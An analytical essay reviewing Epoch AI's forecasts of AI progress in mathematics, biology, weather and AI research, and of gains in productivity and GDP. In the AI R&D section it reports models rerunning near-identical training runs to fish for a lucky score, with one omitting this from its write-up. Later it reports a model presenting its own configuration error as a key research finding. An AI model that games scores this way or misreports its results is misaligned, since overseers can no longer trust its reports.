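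In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The result is a substantive new theorem, because disproving a conjecture means proving its negation.

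The unit distance result came four months before Epoch declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. Epoch had expected AI to solve benchmarks first, then assist mathematicians, and perhaps later prove theorems alone. One likely explanation is that a company can try a model on many open problems and publish a single success, but a model must solve almost every problem in a benchmark to get a near-perfect score.

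### Molecular biology

PoseBusters tests whether AI can predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits against a protein. Epoch counted only "blind" results, in which the model must also predict where on the protein the molecule attaches. Epoch expected AI to solve the benchmark within a few years.

Success on PoseBusters may not carry over to unfamiliar molecules. Epoch cited a test by the biotechnology company Leash Bio in which predictions of whether small molecules would bind to a protein did little or no better than chance. Predicting which proteins interact with each other is harder still, because current methods wrongly identify many pairs as interacting. Epoch also drew a curve for this task but called it highly uncertain.

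ProtocolQA tests models on biologists' written laboratory procedures. Language models had recently solved some multiple-choice biology benchmarks, so Epoch looked at scores on a version of ProtocolQA without answer options, where a model can't rely on elimination or guessing. Epoch expected AI to solve this version by 2030, "albeit with large uncertainty". It saw no clear progress yet on BixBench, a newer benchmark in which a model analyses biological data from start to finish.

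The fast progress in software and mathematics is only weak evidence that these forecasts are too slow as well. A computer can check code or a formal proof in seconds, and developers can generate as many practice problems as they like. Checking a prediction about a molecule often requires a laboratory experiment, as does collecting new training data. Epoch rated reliability and specialist data as serious obstacles to predicting molecules, but not as obstacles in software. New drugs would take even longer because they need clinical trials.

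### Weather

AI was already ahead in weather forecasting when Epoch wrote the report. Traditional forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, often many times with slightly different starting conditions. AI models instead learn from past weather, and they could beat traditional methods by 10–30% on key variables such as temperature, wind and rain. They also need less computing power to run. DeepMind's GenCast took five days to train on 32 chips and can produce a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while leading traditional methods need a supercomputer for hours. AI still depends on physics models, which turn scattered observations into the complete historical records it trains on.

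Epoch expected the next improvements to be in calibration and in forecasts of rare events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance of rain. Rare events such as hurricanes are hard to forecast because historical records contain few examples to learn from. Epoch thought finer-grained records and more live sensor readings would help, if forecasters could get funding and permission to collect them.

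The report was less sure that AI would forecast the weather further ahead. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until a detailed forecast is useless. Epoch puts the traditional limit at about three weeks in one footnote and about two in another, and mentions early research suggesting that AI might go beyond that limit.

For weather, Epoch drew a timeline of milestones instead of fitting a curve to scores. Almost any improvement in hurricane forecasting by 2030 would match its prediction, so this is the safest of the four predictions and the least informative.

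### Why did AI improve faster than projected?

Epoch's caution explains part of the gap between its forecasts and the results. Its baseline left out any task without measurable progress, so an early mathematical breakthrough would exceed it. But caution can't explain the gap in time horizons, where Epoch had a measured trend that became steeper.

New training methods explain this better. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the best time horizons at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in late 2024, so the tenfold increase between them took well over a year and a half, while the ninefold increase that followed took about a year. Reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, works best where a computer can check the answer, and the fastest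 gains have come in those areas. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

A third possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. This would matter most for 2030, because better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. Epoch tested part of this idea in October 2026 by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

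Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed down training. After adjusting for this, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, so models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

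This test used two models and one paper, and the models might have done better on a different problem. But the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

AI does better when people choose the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight set research problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. On this measure of efficiency, the leading models have doubled their advantage every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Yet their final scores show no acceleration.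 Both can be true if extra computing power adds little to the score, because matching even a slightly better score then takes much more of it.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on confidential information from inside the company. Newsroom America describes its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. If the estimate is right, it would be a strong reason to expect the rest of Epoch's forecasts for software and mathematics to prove too slow, but a doubling in late 2026 can't explain an acceleration that began with reasoning models two years earlier.

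## How much would science and the economy gain?

Epoch expects AI assistants to make desk research at least 10–20% more productive by 2030. It also calculates that similar tools used across the economy could eventually raise GDP by 1% to 10%. By the end of 2026, AI use had grown quickly, but economists had found only small effects on productivity.

### Productivity in desk research

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that by 2030 scientists will have assistants comparable to the coding assistants that programmers had in 2025. It thinks they will likely raise day-to-day productivity by 10–20% "at minimum" in work that doesn't involve experiments. The gain could be larger, because AI has improved a lot since researchers collected the data behind that figure.

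*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

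In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

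Epoch cites a review of seven studies. Six found gains of 20–70%, and METR's found the slowdown. Epoch accepts that METR's study may be the most thorough of the seven, and takes 20% as its starting point. That is a sensible central guess, but "at minimum" is too strong when one of the best studies found a negative effect. A scientist who has spent years on a problem also has more in common with METR's developers, who were experts in their own code, than with the average Copilot user. The better argument for Epoch's figure is that both trials tested tools far weaker than those of 2026.

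Epoch AI says in its summary that the improvement applies "within tasks", so the gain for a whole job would be smaller. If a biologist spends half her time at a desk and AI makes that half 20% more productive, she gets about 9% more done overall.

### Obstacles to use

Epoch AI considers four things that could keep a capable model from being useful:

- **Reliability.** Small changes to a benchmark question can make a language model do worse. Errors matter less where people can check the output quickly.
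- **Fit with existing work.** People may have to reorganise many connected tasks before AI saves them time.
- **Cost.** This includes both running the model and changing how people work.
- **Specialist data.** Some fields are short of training data.

Epoch rates each field with ticks and crosses, which the table puts into words.

| Field | Reliability | Fit with existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
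|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable |
| Mathematics | Probably manageable | Unclear | Clearly manageable | Probably manageable |
| Predicting molecules | Likely barrier | Clearly manageable | Clearly manageable | Likely barrier |
| Biology desk research | Possible barrier | Probably manageable | Clearly manageable | Probably manageable |
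| Weather prediction | Unclear | Clearly manageable | Probably manageable | Probably manageable |

The report's top rating for how well AI fits into existing software work looks generous after METR's trial, in which skilled developers lost time even with working tools. Its doubt about mathematics now looks too cautious. Epoch saw little real-world success there in 2025 and thought mathematicians might have to start formalising their proofs before AI could help much. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Neither finding measures how much time the researchers saved.

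Epoch's confidence about cost has held up best. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question to run. Less than 18 months later, another model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Harder tasks need more computation, which offsets some of the fall in price. But if the computation per task grew fivefold a year while the price of computation fell tenfold, the cost of a task would still halve every year. Changing how people work may well cost more than running the models, and those costs are much harder to predict.

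### Why drugs will take longer

A new drug typically takes eight years to get through clinical trials and approval. One that entered trials when Epoch AI published its report would reach patients in about 2033, however quickly AI improved in the meantime. Epoch concludes that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025.

AI could save more time before trials begin. Epoch cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the first research on a new drug target and the first clinical trial. AI could also design drugs that are less likely to fail. About half the drugs that enter each of the three trial phases fail, so only one in eight passes all three. If 60% passed each phase, more than one in five would get through, and a company would have to start trials of about five drugs for each success instead of eight. Epoch also mentions a possible exception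 to the long wait, a process like the one for mRNA vaccines that lets developers update a product each year without restarting approval.

Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is an early test of this forecast. The company announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it called the first for a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, which would be between late 2029 and late 2030. At the failure rate Epoch cites, the drug has roughly an even chance of passing this phase.

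Approval of rentosertib by 2030 would contradict the report's executive summary, which calls it unlikely that AI's contributions will lead to any approved products by then. The narrower claim about the tools of 2025 would still hold, because rentosertib was already in human trials by 2025. Epoch acknowledges in a footnote that, on a broad definition of AI, drugs developed with AI's help arguably exist already.

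### How much could GDP rise?

Epoch AI starts from an estimate that people could do about 34% of US work tasks remotely, and treats these as the tasks that AI could speed up. Doubling output in a tenth of these tasks would raise GDP by 1–2%, and doubling it in half of them would raise GDP by 6–10%. A 10% increase in output across half of them would add about 1%.

These gains are much smaller than the increases in output behind them because most work stays as it was, and the unchanged work can become a bottleneck. Take a company whose staff spend half their effort writing software and half selling it. AI doubles the amount of software they write. If extra software were a perfect substitute for extra selling, the company's output would rise by 50%, the average of a doubling and no change. In practice someone has to sell the software. A common way to model tasks that depend on each other is:

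L = 1 / (s/m + (1 − s))

Here s is the share of work that AI speeds up, m is how many times as much of that work gets done, and L is the new output divided by the old. With s = 0.5 and m = 2, L is 1.33, so output rises by 33% instead of 50%. If AI wrote ten times as much software, output would rise by 82%. Output could never more than double, however much software AI wrote, because the company would still have the same sales team.

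Epoch describes its model only in words, but assuming either that tasks depend on each other or that they are perfect substitutes gives results close to its national figures. Half of the remote tasks make up 17% of all work. Doubling output on them is like having 9% more labour under the first assumption, or 17% more under the second. If labour accounts for 60% of output and capital stays the same, GDP grows in proportion to labour raised to the power 0.6, which gives a rise of between 5.5% and 10%. The same calculation for a tenth of remote tasks gives 1% to 2%.

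Two effects could reduce the gain. In the Baumol effect, the tasks that AI can't do take up a growing share of spending and wages as automated tasks become cheap. Epoch's model already includes this through the dependence between tasks. The model leaves out the Engel effect, in which people spend more on discretionary goods and services as they get richer. AI may do little to make those cheaper. Epoch cites an estimate that the two effects together reduced US growth by about a quarter between 1948 and 2014. A reduction of that size would not change the overall conclusion.

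Epoch says that even the 1–2% case would produce "trillions of dollars in economic value". In the United States alone, where GDP is about $34 trillion, the gain would be $340–680 billion a year. To reach trillions, Epoch has to apply the US share of remote work to the whole world, where GDP is roughly $120 trillion and a 1–2% gain is $1.2–2.4 trillion. But poorer countries have fewer jobs that people can do remotely, and elsewhere in the report Epoch assumes that such work makes up only about a quarter of the world's work tasks. With that share, the gain falls to about $0.9–1.8 trillion. Epoch notes that poorer countries also contribute less to world GDP, so it is reasonable to expect a figure between the two estimates.

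### Research or broad automation?

Erdil and Barnett based their case for broad automation on where economic growth has come from. As Epoch AI summarises their argument, formal research and development accounts for about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity, and productivity growth accounts for about half of GDP growth, so research directly accounts for about a tenth of GDP growth. Capital deepening (giving workers more and better equipment) accounts for about half of productivity growth, and the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job. On these figures, the quickest way for AI to increase output is to do large amounts of ordinary work.

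This way of counting understates the value of research. When a hospital becomes more productive by buying an MRI scanner, economists record the gain as capital deepening, even though the scanner had to be invented first. Epoch cites estimates, based on scarce data, that society gains about twice as much from research as the organisation that pays for it. GDP also misses much of what people value in research, such as a longer life after a cure for a disease. Some gains can be measured in money, and Epoch cites an estimate that better hurricane forecasts alone saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020.

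Erdil and Barnett are probably right over a period as short as five years. A company can use a coding assistant the day it buys one, but a mathematical result may take years to become useful in applied research. Epoch notes that most of the software work AI already automates is commercial rather than scientific. The main exception would be research on AI itself, though the models that Owen and Bye tested could not yet match a good human idea.

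### How fast will people adopt it?

Economists who study how innovations spread distinguish between inventing something, making it practical, getting people to start using it and having it in use everywhere. The later stages are often the slowest because they depend on laws, habits and organisations. A fair objection is that Epoch moves too easily from what AI can do to how much of the economy's work it will do. If AI drafts planning applications in seconds but officials take months to decide on them, those decisions are a bottleneck for the country, just as having too few salespeople is for a company.

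Epoch AI has a good answer to one part of this question, whether there will be enough computing power. It expects the world to have the equivalent of 600 million Nvidia H100 chips by 2030. About three billion people work about a third of the time, and about a quarter of their tasks can be done remotely. Running one H100 per worker during those tasks would take about 250 million chips, less than half of the total. Supply would be tight if a single training run also used 40% of the world's chips, but falling prices leave some room. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch estimate that the world could soon run up to nearly two billion AI agents if they used cheap models.

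Epoch is less convincing on how quickly institutions will change. It points out that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology, and that companies have strong incentives to use it. But its GDP model contains no dates. Epoch infers that a 1–2% gain in GDP could arrive as soon as 2030 because AI companies' projected revenue roughly matches a gain of that size. Spending can run well ahead of benefits, though. In Epoch's own example, online sales took about a decade to match what IT companies had invested in 1999, and many of those investors lost their money in the meantime. Epoch also finds it "hard to imagine" that AI could greatly speed up half of all remote work by 2030, so the 6–10% figure is a long-term possibility rather than a forecast.

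Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI almost daily has more than doubled. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has older causes.

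Epoch's tests on its own work help to explain this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met 100%. Hong's November test included the two models that led Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, and the verdict was the same.

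Meeting 65% of the criteria saves less than 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have had to read the work closely to avoid publishing a false result.

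The benefits may therefore arrive in jumps. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If many other tasks are close to being partly automated, productivity could rise quickly after years of little change. But Epoch is one small employer whose staff know AI unusually well, so its experience is a weak guide to when this might happen elsewhere.

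AI's most visible effect on US GDP comes from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but most of it went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US output. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

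Furman's figures measure the extra demand from building AI and deliberately leave out any productivity gained from using it, so they can't be compared with Epoch's 1–2%. He thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The lack of clear signs is weak evidence against Epoch's lower estimate, because a gain of 1% spread over five years is only 0.2 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal ups and downs of the economy. A gain of 6–10% by 2030 would be easy to see, because with four years left, AI would have to add about 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to growth every year.
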